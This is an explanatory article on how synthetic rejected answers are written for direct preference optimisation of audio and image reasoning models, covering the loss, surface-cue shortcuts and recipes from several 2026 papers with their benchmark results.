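# Synthetic rejected answers for preference training in audio and visual reasoning: how they are made and what they teach by mistake

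## Preference pairs and how direct preference optimisation learns from them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, one answer is labelled better (the chosen answer) and the other worse (the rejected answer, or negative). Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers of models that reason about sounds and images often instruct a second language model to write the rejected answer with a particular kind of mistake. The trained model may then learn to avoid that mistake, or it may learn some accidental difference between the two answers, depending largely on how the developers made the pairs.

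Most models that accept audio are text models with an added front end. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design, in which an encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors and a projector maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Larger "omni" models combine several kinds of input in one stream. The model in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, processes text, images, sound and video in chronological order, with about one audio token for every 160 milliseconds.

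Many of these models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are the reasoning trace. Guo and colleagues write the probability of a trace $R$ and an answer $Y$, given audio $A$ and a text instruction $X$, as

$$P(R, Y \mid A, X) = P(R \mid A, X)\; P(Y \mid A, X, R).$$

The second factor contains $R$, so a mishearing in the trace can carry over into the answer.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they show the model a question with a good answer and raise the probability of every token in that answer. Because SFT only raises probabilities, the model learns to produce everything in the example, including any mistakes. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried adding traces that begin with a mistake and then correct it. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point on all three of their main audio tests, and they moved those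 traces to a later DPO stage, where the model can learn to avoid a text.

### Where the two answers come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the original method for text, in which the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each question and a person picks the better one. This is expensive for sound and images, because the person has to listen or look before judging. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) calls human annotation of multimodal training data "very expensive and unsustainable", and Guo and colleagues list the scarcity of reasoning data that truly depends on audio among the main obstacles in their field.

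People also disagree about which answer is better. Kim and colleagues had twelve graduate students listen to clips and compare pairs of reasoning traces, with two students judging each pair. When both traces were meant to be correct, the two students agreed on the better one only half the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Telling a right trace from a wrong one is easier, so this result is a reason to doubt fine judgements of quality more than preference labels in general.

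Chosen answers are easier to find than rejected ones. Existing datasets already pair questions with correct answers, and some include a short trace; Kim and colleagues started from 338,000 audio clips that came with both. The data does not include believable mistakes about those same clips. Unrelated sentences are of little use as rejected answers, because a competent model hardly needs training to avoid them.

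That leaves developers two main sources of rejected answers. A sampled negative is a wrong answer that the model in training gave while trying to be right. A prompted negative comes from a model told to make a mistake. That model often cannot hear the clip and works from a text description instead. Prompted negatives can yield far more usable data. From 50,000 questions, Kim and colleagues obtained 4,100 usable traces in one run when they built on the model's own errors, and 31,400 when they built on prompted ones.

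### The loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice between two options. In this model, each answer $y$ to an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the reward and then trained the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this second problem has an exact solution:

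$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, but it is the same for both answers and vanishes when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

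$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. In an audio dataset, $x$ is the clip and the question, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("l" for loser). The model being trained, also called the policy, is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the parameters that training adjusts. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has moved an answer's probability from its value under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times the amount by which the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's.

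Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero. The loss is therefore $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for any pair, even one whose rejected answer is gibberish. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$, the value that Kim and colleagues used, and that after some training the chosen answer's log-ratio is 5 higher than the rejected answer's. The margin is then $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(1) \approx 0.313$. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. Because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, a change this large can come from small shifts of 0.05 in each of a hundred tokens, or from a single word.

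The gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over the same pairs as before, $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of steepest increase in the parameters, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the reward implied by the model's probabilities. Training steps against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\cdot)$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the margin grows.

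| Log-ratio difference (β = 0.2) | Margin | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair that the model already separates widely therefore has almost no further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model's output degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Kim and colleagues add an ordinary SFT loss to keep training stable.

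### What the label leaves out

Neither formula includes the reason for a preference. The label only determines which text is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that distinguishes the two texts, even if that feature is unrelated to why one of them is wrong.

In an invented clip, a dog barks twice and then a door closes. The question is how many times the dog barks, and the chosen answer is, "The dog barks twice, and then a door closes. The answer is two." Here are three possible rejected answers.

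- Only the count is wrong: "The dog barks three times, and then a door closes. The answer is three."
- The count is wrong and the text is longer: "The dog barks three times, and then a door closes. The barks are loud and close together, which suggests that somebody has come to the house. The answer is three."
- The count is wrong and the phrasing differs: "I can hear what might be three barks before somebody shuts a door."

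The answer with only the count wrong is a hard negative, meaning that it differs from the chosen answer only in the detail that makes it wrong. Both answers open with "The dog barks", and the gradients for those shared words cancel exactly. The gradients for the words after the count nearly cancel, but those words follow different text in each answer. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the difference between "twice" and "three times", as the developer intends.

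With the longer answer, the model can also lower the loss by making the extra sentence about visitors less likely. With the rephrased answer, it can lower the loss without changing the probability of any count. If training makes "I can hear what might be" 148 times less probable as an opening and changes nothing else, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313, the same as if the model had learned to count barks. The weight on the pair also drops from 0.5 to 0.269, which weakens the training signal for counting. Length, wording and stock phrases are surface cues, meaning features that distinguish the two answers but have no bearing on which is correct.

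One such pair does little harm. If rejected answers were longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the effects on length would roughly cancel over the dataset, leaving the count as the consistent difference. Prompted negatives make that cancellation less likely. One model writes all of them under one set of instructions, while the chosen answers often come from somewhere else, so any habit of that model is paired with the rejected label thousands of times.

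Even a hard negative does not guarantee grounding, the dependence of an answer on what is in the sound or image. From the barking pair alone, a model could learn to prefer "two" to "three" for every clip, regardless of the audio. Grounding has to come from varied pairs or from a change to the training method.

There is some direct evidence that DPO learns mostly from the easier difference when one label covers several. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the same loss for image models, with the trace and the final answer joined into a single $y$. They also trained a variant on pairs that shared one trace and differed only in the final answer. This variant invented objects about as often as the model trained on pairs that differed in both, so the contrast between good and bad traces had apparently taught that model little.

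### DPO beside online reinforcement learning

The original form of DPO is "offline", meaning that the pairs exist before training begins. In the main alternative, the model generates new answers during training and is rewarded for those that pass a check. *Visual-RFT++* (2026) gives the usual definition of this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a direct test of correctness replaces the trained reward network of earlier methods. A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose a model answers the barking question eight times and gets it right six times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +0.58 and each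 wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

This method doesn't require anyone to write rejected answers. The same model produces both right and wrong answers from the same prompt, so they don't differ in who wrote them, though wrong answers may still be longer or hedge more. Like the DPO label, the reward doesn't show why an answer was preferred, since a lucky guess of "two" gets the same 1 as careful counting. The method needs questions with checkable answers, but no example reasoning traces to imitate. *OmniSeek* (2026) describes training of this kind on about 31,000 audio-visual questions without annotated reasoning. The model must also sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because if all eight answers in a group get the same score, there is nothing to compare.

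By 2026 this had become the usual way to train reasoning. *SpeechGym* (2026) calls it standard, and both *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Omni* describe reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on the outputs of others) for the part of the model that reasons, with no separate DPO stage. Developers still use DPO, but increasingly run it "online", on answers the model has just produced. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares these methods on an 8-billion-parameter model using IFEval, a text test of whether answers obey explicit instructions. The starting model scored 80.2, and offline DPO left it at 80.0. Online DPO raised the score to 86.1, reinforcement learning to 85.8, and reinforcement learning followed by online DPO to 89.6.

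I would not read this as a verdict on prompted negatives in audio. → 

The test involved only text, and the offline pairs came from 24 other models rather than from a writer told to make mistakes. The offline and online runs also used different judge models. Offline DPO did raise the score on a second instruction test, Multi-IF, from 74.0 to 77.2. For the 70-billion-parameter version, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers, so the developers ran offline DPO first.

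For audio, most of the evidence comes from three multiple-choice tests:

- MMAU, by Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *MMAU*, has 10,000 questions on speech, environmental sound and music; most papers report its 1,000-question "test-mini" part.
- MMAR, by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MMAR*, has 1,000 questions that need several steps of reasoning about real-world sound, music, speech and mixtures of them.
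- MMSU, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MMSU*, has 5,000 questions on spoken language, covering both perception and reasoning.

*AudioRSI* (2026) describes MMAU as the field's usual primary test. The best models in the Qwen Team's 2026 comparison score around 80 on MMAU, MMAR and MMSU. Research on preference pairs mostly uses smaller models with lower scores. Kim and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 71.5 on MMAU test-mini, 56.7 on MMAR and 60.6 on MMSU. SFT raised these scores to 76.3, 62.2 and 65.0, and DPO with prompted negatives raised them to 78.2, 63.7 and 66.0. A later round of GRPO gave 78.7, 64.9 and 65.3. The DPO step therefore added 19 correct answers per 1,000 questions on MMAU and 15 on MMAR. Each gain comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence for ranking one way of writing rejected answers above another.

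## Prompting for a wrong answer about a sound

A text-only language model can write a believable mistake about a sound if it is given a description of the sound. Two groups published their full instructions for this in 2026. Kim and colleagues use a text model to write a whole wrong reasoning trace, while *DIFFA-2* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write a single wrong answer. In both cases, the model works only from the description, so it cannot detect errors in it.

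### Turning the clip into text

Kim and colleagues start with an audio captioner, Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, which writes several paragraphs about the events in the clip and what they suggest. For pitch, loudness and timbre, they convert the sound into a spectrogram, an image that shows time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and intensity as colour. They add numbered axes and grid lines so that Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that takes images as input, can read off values, and they instruct it not to guess what made the sound.

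The sound is first turned into a picture because audio models are often poor at low-level detail. When Kim and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio-Instruct for the acoustic characteristics of a recording of a crying baby, it described a man singing sadly in B-flat minor. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised an infant in distress but also described rapid swings in pitch that, according to them, the signal does not contain. The reading of the spectrogram did not mention a baby, but it placed one sustained sound between 0 and 1.8 seconds, near-silence until 2.3 seconds and another sustained sound after that.

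Specialised programs supply the timing. Whisper-large-v3 transcribes speech with time stamps, pyannote marks who speaks when, and a detector lists sound events with their start and end. Kim and colleagues run the detector at two confidence thresholds, 0.2 and 0.5, to catch faint events as well as prominent ones. For music, two more programs add tempo, sections and chords. To test whether the extra material helped, they gave the captions to a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, which answered questions from five audio tests without the sound. Its accuracy rose as they added the acoustic and timing parts to the captions.

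The tools sometimes disagree. One printed description covers a nine-second beer commercial. The captioner reports a V8 engine at the start and five voices. The event detector labels the same opening as a horse's neigh, at both thresholds, and Pyannote detects two speakers, one of them for less than a fifth of a second. Suppose the question were about the opening sound and the trace treated as correct named the engine. A text model asked for a believable mishearing could take the neigh from the description. If the detector were right, DPO would then push the trained model away from the true answer.

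### Instructions for the mistake

Kim and colleagues give the question, the correct trace, the correct answer and the description to Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct, a text model, and ask for a trace that leads to a wrong answer. Their printed prompt sets these requirements:

- The trace must be coherent, step by step and internally consistent.
- It should look reasonable but contain subtle mistakes, such as a misheard event or time, a wrong assumption or an overlooked detail.
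- It must not contradict facts at random.
- In a multiple-choice question, the wrong answer must be one of the options.
- The wording of the question and the options must stay the same.
- The length should be close to that of the correct trace, with a ceiling of about 100 words.
- The model must not copy the correct trace, and must produce a "new and distinct reasoning process".

The rules on length and on valid options remove two surface cues that DPO could otherwise pick up.

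Kim and colleagues say that they instruct the model to keep the length and structural format of the correct trace. Their prompt covers length and calls for coherent steps, but it does not include an instruction to keep the correct trace's structure, and it calls for a new reasoning process. The two are consistent if "format" just means a short paragraph of steps. Either way, a trace with a new line of argument shares far fewer words with the correct one than a hard negative does, so the pair also trains the model on the order of the steps and the choice of adjectives.

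The prompt also leaves the kind of mistake open. Kim and colleagues describe the errors as misperceptions of fine details in the description, but the prompt doesn't require the text model to use the description, and it allows wrong assumptions as well as misheard events. The text model can therefore meet every requirement by drawing a bad conclusion from sounds it reports correctly. Training on such a pair may improve reasoning but would teach little about listening.

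Kim and colleagues collect wrong traces for the original questions and for a harder set written by the same text model. For example, a request to summarise a speaker's advice becomes a question about how the speaker's intonation distinguishes hopeless failure from greater success. On a sample of 10,000 questions, their starting model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on the originals to 63.0% on the harder versions. These harder questions leave more room for errors that only careful listening would expose.

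The text model also checks each harder question against the description, to confirm that a listener could answer it and that the stated answer is correct. The wrong traces get no equivalent check. Kim and colleagues check the longer traces that begin with a mistake and then correct it, but they tell the checking model to judge only the correction.

### A violin in a dance track

In one printed example, the question is which instrument provides the rhythmic foundation of a clip. The options are harmonica, flute, violin and drums, and the correct answer is drums. The description includes a powerful kick drum on every beat, sharp synthetic snare hits and a pulsating, low-frequency bassline. The invented trace is a 56-word argument for the violin.

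The wrong answer begins by describing a pulsing low tone that resembles a bowed string instrument. This is the intended kind of mishearing. The clip does have a pulsing low sound, the bassline. A listener might conceivably mistake a sustained electronic note for a bowed string, and someone who has only the text cannot rule that out.

The rest of the trace is easier to fault. It describes drums that are present but masked by heavy compression, and a violin with a "subtle" melody as the "true rhythmic anchor". The masking claim is an error about the sound, since the kick drum is powerful in the description. But even a reader who has never heard the clip can learn from the trace that it contains drums, which usually carry the beat. A subtle melody is also unlikely to anchor the rhythm, and the low tone is a poor reason to name a violin, whose lowest open string sounds at about 196 hertz, well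 above most basslines.

A model trained on this pair could therefore widen the margin by learning that drums keep the beat, which it very probably knew already. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues had a reasoning model extend the violin trace, one version reached the right option partly by arguing that the kick drum is typically the foundation in dance music, an argument that would work for thousands of other recordings.

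Mistakes about timing are harder to detect from the text alone. If a question asked whether the snare enters before or after the singer, a wrong trace that reversed the order would contain nothing implausible, and a reader would need the recording to refute it. Kim and colleagues list timing in their prompt as one thing to get wrong, so their method can produce such traces. They printed the violin trace to compare ways of extending it, and it may not be typical, since listeners who checked a sample of the wrong traces found most of them believable.

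### One wrong detail and a flag

DIFFA-2 is an audio model built on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Zhou and colleagues train it in four stages and use preference pairs in the last. They take questions and answers from their fine-tuning data, use the existing answer as the chosen one and prompt a language model to write a bad one. They give the language model the question, the good answer and a description of the audio, and tell it that it will not receive the audio.

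The bad answer must be fluent, superficially reasonable and a direct reply to the question. It must also be partly wrong about the audio, either by misstating an attribute or event or by omitting a key detail. Zhou and colleagues suggest errors about rhythm, sound type, emotion and gender, and exclude answers that are worse only in style or verbosity. These instructions restrict the error to the sound more tightly than those of Kim and colleagues.

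They also exclude "I don't know", which is sensible because a dataset full of rejected answers of this kind would teach the model never to admit that it cannot tell.

The prompt's weakness is that it allows a rejected answer that only leaves out a detail. If the good answer is "A woman speaks while water runs in the background", then "A woman speaks" satisfies the instruction, even though it is true. DPO would make this true statement less likely, and because the rejected answer is shorter, the model could learn over many such pairs to favour length.

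After writing the bad answer, the same model adds an explanation and then a flag, "usable", set to true or false. It is told to choose false if the two answers are too similar or if it is not confident that the good one is clearly better. Zhou and colleagues keep only the pairs marked true. This can remove bad answers that merely paraphrase the good one, but it cannot catch mistakes in the description, because the model has nothing else to check the answers against. It may also discard some of the most useful pairs. In the barking example, the answers with "twice" and "three times" are nearly identical in wording but clearly differ in correctness, and the instruction does not specify which kind of similarity counts.

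Zhou and colleagues trained on about 3,000 pairs using variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), which keeps the DPO loss but replaces exact log-probabilities with estimates. The estimates are needed because a diffusion model, unlike a left-to-right model, does not give an exact log-probability for a whole answer. To make each estimate, they mask random parts of the answer, measure how well the model restores them, and average over four samples. They use the same masks for the reference model, so an easy mask raises both estimates and most of its effect cancels in the log-ratio, which is the difference between them.

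The scores before and after this stage were as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini, overall | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| – sound | 74.77 | 76.28 |
| – music | 62.57 | 63.47 |
| – speech | 67.27 | 69.07 |
| MMSU, overall | 59.41 | 60.45 |
| – perception | 44.16 | 45.58 |
| – reasoning | 75.70 | 76.40 |

The model gave 14 more correct answers out of 1,000 on MMAU and 52 more out of 5,000 on MMSU, which is respectable for so few pairs. The larger gain on MMSU is in perception, where training against errors about the sound ought to help. But the MMSU score for reasoning about how people speak, which includes emotion and speaker traits, fell from 44.48 to 43.58, although emotion and gender were among the errors that Zhou and colleagues asked for. They did not train a comparison model on other rejected answers or continue fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, so the written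 mistakes may not account for all of the gains.

### Sounds that nobody recorded

A third recipe from 2026 focuses on models reporting sounds that are not in a recording. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with public recordings that several people had captioned. Gemini 3 Pro compared the captions, and the team kept about 8,000 clips whose captions agreed. Using only the captions, Gemini then named four sounds absent from each clip. Two were plausible for the scene, such as a cow mooing in an outdoor recording, and two were random, such as beeping in a nature recording.

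Seth and colleagues turned each absent sound into explicit and implicit questions. An explicit question might be "Is a cow mooing?", while an implicit one, such as "How many times does the cow moo?", assumes the sound is there. In some clips, they also added a synthetic voice that claims to have heard the sound. Their training set of 120,000 preference pairs also includes ordinary factual questions, because a model trained only on false premises might learn to deny everything. The rejected answers to these factual questions omit real sounds or add false ones.

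Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on these pairs with DPO and tested on held-out clips. The score is how often it accepted the invented sound, so lower is better. For clips with added speech, the explicit question asks the model to describe everything audible.

| False claim | Invented sound | Explicit question, before → after (%) | Implicit question, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the question | Random | 23.6 → 13.9 | 68.7 → 39.0 |
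| In the question | Plausible | 28.3 → 33.2 | 79.2 → 40.2 |
| In added speech | Random | 68.9 → 68.9 | 59.6 → 40.6 |
| In added speech | Plausible | 94.6 → 67.8 | 96.7 → 86.6 |

The model improved on all four kinds of implicit question, in one case by half. Its results on explicit questions were mixed, and it got worse when the question named a plausible sound. Seth and colleagues report no scores for questions about sounds that are present, so it is unclear whether the ordinary questions kept the model from habitually denying that it heard a sound.

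A caption that doesn't mention a sound is weak evidence that the sound is absent. People mention what stands out, so a caption about a park may leave out a distant dog. Plausible sounds are the most likely to be in the recording but missing from the caption. Agreement among captions reduces this risk only a little, since several people can all ignore the same faint bark.

*AudioLens* (2026) controls the mix of mistakes in its rejected answers. The task is to sort speech recordings into groups, and the rejected answers are wrong groupings. The developers class each one as a near miss, a merger of groups that should be separate, or a split of a group that should stay whole, and then balance the types in the training data. They also favour wrong groupings that are hard for the starting model to distinguish from the right one. Kim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues list possible errors in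 their prompts but set no quotas, so a text model that tends to produce one type of mistake could repeat it throughout the data.

Multiple-choice questions already include wrong answers, so none has to be written. Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, pick one of the wrong options at random as the rejected answer. Both answers are single letters, so they cannot differ in length or phrasing, but they also contain no reasoning to correct. Training raised validation accuracy from 56.0% to 71.4%, but the contrast between right and wrong letters contributed little. Without it, accuracy still reached 70.4% because of two other terms in the loss, one of which compares intact with damaged audio.

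Degraded text can also be used to train a reward model. *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write explanations of a speaker's emotion at several set levels of quality, then trained a reward model on 101,400 scored explanations and used it to guide reinforcement learning. Each explanation has separate scores for factual alignment, interpretation, completeness and fluency. A fluent explanation with a wrong fact can therefore score high on fluency and low on factual alignment, a distinction that a DPO label cannot record.

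### Absent sounds in ordinary fine-tuning

Audio models still often invent sounds. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of ten models, even the two best hallucinated in more than 30% of their responses. Some developers address this by training models on "negative samples", which are true statements about what a clip lacks. Unlike rejected answers, these are statements the model learns to produce.

Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, give a text model the caption of a clip and ask it to list absent sounds. For "A woman talks nearby as water pours", it listed a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog. During training, they replace the caption with the audio and use the list as the target, with the usual next-token prediction loss. They train only a small adapter between the audio encoder and the text model, and keep the text model's parameters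 fixed.

One experiment compared two training sets of equal size. The first described only sounds that were present, while half the examples in the second were about absent sounds. On yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is in a clip, the mixed set raised accuracy from 66.3% to 77.5%. The share of "yes" answers fell from 74.8% to 63.4%, so part of the improvement came from the model answering "yes" less often. Accuracy on general audio questions also rose, from 81.5% to 84.3%, which suggests that the model had not simply become more likely to say no.

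Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions depended heavily on which model wrote the mixed data. It was 77.5% with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the text model that the audio system was built on, and 52.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kuan and Lee attribute the difference to LLaMA's text already matching the audio system's own way of writing. Their targets, like the invented sounds of Seth and colleagues, rest on the assumption that a sound missing from the caption is also missing from the clip.

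The target answer in a negative sample can also be a statement that the question can't be answered. In *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors*, Nam (2026) fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni on 4,738 questions that it could answer only with the right audio. Nam added 237 questions with the audio removed and "Cannot be determined from the audio" as the target answer. Accuracy on a development set of 1,607 questions reached 67.27%, compared with 66.21% without the added questions and 65.90% before fine-tuning. Increasing the added questions from 5% to 20% of the main set lowered accuracy to 66.21%.

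Nam then trained the best version further with DPO, and accuracy fell to 66.46%, a difference of 13 questions. Two repeats of the fine-tuning with new random seeds were 0.8 and 1.9 points below the original run under stricter scoring, so chance alone could explain a gap of this size between fine-tuning and DPO.

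## Prompting for a wrong answer about an image

Developers of image models were already prompting for wrong answers in early 2024. They could show the picture to the model that wrote these answers, whereas the text models in the audio recipes had only a description of the sound.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called POVID in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 questions with correct answers from the fine-tuning data of LLaVA, an open image model, and used those answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then made the rejected answers by adding mistakes to the correct ones. In captions, it added objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, changed how objects relate to each other, or changed attributes such as colour. In answers with reasoning, it altered the steps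 and changed the conclusion only if the new steps required it, so a rejected answer could still reach the right conclusion through wrong steps.

One picture shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected caption, written by GPT-4V, wrongly gives them fishing poles. This mistake is well chosen because men in small boats often fish, so a model that relies on what usually goes together might well mention poles. But the two captions differ in much more than the poles. GPT-4V also described the standing man as sitting, said both men were watching the television, and wrote 107 words where the correct caption has 89.

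The second rejected answer in POVID comes from the model in training. The developers blur the image $I$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$I^n = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; I + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon.$$

As the number of noise steps $k$ grows, $\bar\xi_k$ shrinks towards zero and less of the picture remains. At each position, the model receives the noised image and the correct answer up to that point, and its most probable next word goes into the rejected answer. In one example, the picture contains a knife and a plate, and the text so far mentions the knife. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate" because forks and knives often occur together, and with heavy noise the most probable word is "pixel".

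*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, restates the combined loss. With the log-ratio $h_\theta$ from the DPO loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\alpha\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta_1\, h_\theta(y_l^t) - \beta_2\, h^n_\theta(y_l^n)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_l^t$ is GPT-4V's answer, $y_l^n$ is the answer from the noised image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. The term $h^n_\theta$ is the log-ratio with the noised image as input. Training therefore makes "fork" less likely when the picture is noisy, and it helps with clean pictures only if that effect generalizes to them. The constant $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, because it depends on the input and the inputs differ. The loss is a practical combination of two signals and does not follow from the Bradley–Terry model as ordinary DPO does.

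For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object from 66.8% to 39.6% with GPT-4V's answers alone, to 50.4% with the noised images alone, and to 31.8% with both. On POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the score rose only from 85.9 to 86.9. A model can avoid mentioning absent objects by mentioning fewer objects, so the caption figures may overstate how much the model's perception improved.

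### Editing only the words that matter

Later work limits how much of the answer may change. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) also withhold the image from the model that writes the wrong answer. They give GPT-4o a question and its correct answer as text, and it changes the words that make the answer correct. They argue that language models understand text more reliably than image models understand pictures. The picture is hardly necessary for this edit anyway, because if the correct answer is four planes, "six" is wrong whatever else the picture contains. The same kind of edit would work on the barking dog example.

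The pipeline, VaPR, starts from the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning set. Wadhawan and colleagues remove text-only questions, multiple-choice questions and requests for the coordinates of a box, which give too little text to edit usefully. They also remove questions about reading text in an image, because that skill depends more on image resolution. They keep yes-or-no questions, but with full-sentence answers and equal numbers of yes and no answers, because image models tend to answer yes too often.

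A keyword search then sorts the remaining examples, about 270,000, into ten categories. For example, "where" indicates a question about position and "many" a question about number. Questions that match several categories form a separate group, and those that match none are treated as questions about objects. The team drew 30,000 examples from these categories. Counting has the largest share, at 16.7%, and captions have 6.7%.

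Each category has its own prompt. The one for colour has these main rules:

- Change the colours in the answer so that it becomes incorrect.
- Change other words only where grammar or fluency requires it.
- Use colours that the object could realistically have, without elaborate names.
- Do not use any colour on the "penalty list".
- List the new colours separately.

Wadhawan and colleagues preferred these prompts to general ones, which often led the editor to change details irrelevant to the question, add words or alter the style. A general request for a wrong answer doesn't specify which part of the answer to change. For example, an editor asked to make "There are four planes visible in the image" wrong could replace the planes with birds. The pair would then train the model on naming objects, although the question was about number. The counting prompt requires a new number, and the edit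 shown in the paper changes only "four" to "six". Across the dataset, the two answers in a pair differ in length by three tokens on average, and annotators accepted 97% of a sample as hard negatives.

The penalty list is meant to keep the editor from overusing the same wrong answers. If the editor often chose the same wrong colour, for example, the model could learn to avoid that colour everywhere. For colours, counts and captions, the pipeline lists the most used values and updates the list after every ten edits. (Wadhawan and colleagues give its length as two values in some places and ten in a worked example.) If an edit uses a listed value, the editor tries once more, and after a second failure the question returns to the pool. In the worked example, an orange, blue and silver subway train becomes pink, turquoise and white. A version with black fails because black is on the list at the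 time.

The list reduces repetition but doesn't remove it. Three of the four colour edits that the team prints together include orange. The list also pushes the editor towards unusual colours. The fourth edit changes a white living room to turquoise, and a model could learn to reject that answer without using the picture, because turquoise living rooms are rare.

Captions contain many facts, so the pipeline alters them in two steps. GPT-4o first lists the details in the caption with their types, such as the colour of an aeroplane or the height of some buildings. The pipeline then picks between half and three-quarters of these details at random, and GPT-4o changes each one. In the printed example, a green aeroplane in the middle of the road becomes a yellow one at the side, and the tall buildings around it become short. The altered captions keep the style of the originals but contain several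 errors each.

### What the edits taught

Wadhawan and colleagues trained three families of image models on the 30,000 pairs and tested them on ten benchmarks. The average gains were 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are relative gains, so the differences in points are smaller. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on the chosen answers alone. The averages below, calculated from the published scores, are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

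| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 62.9 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

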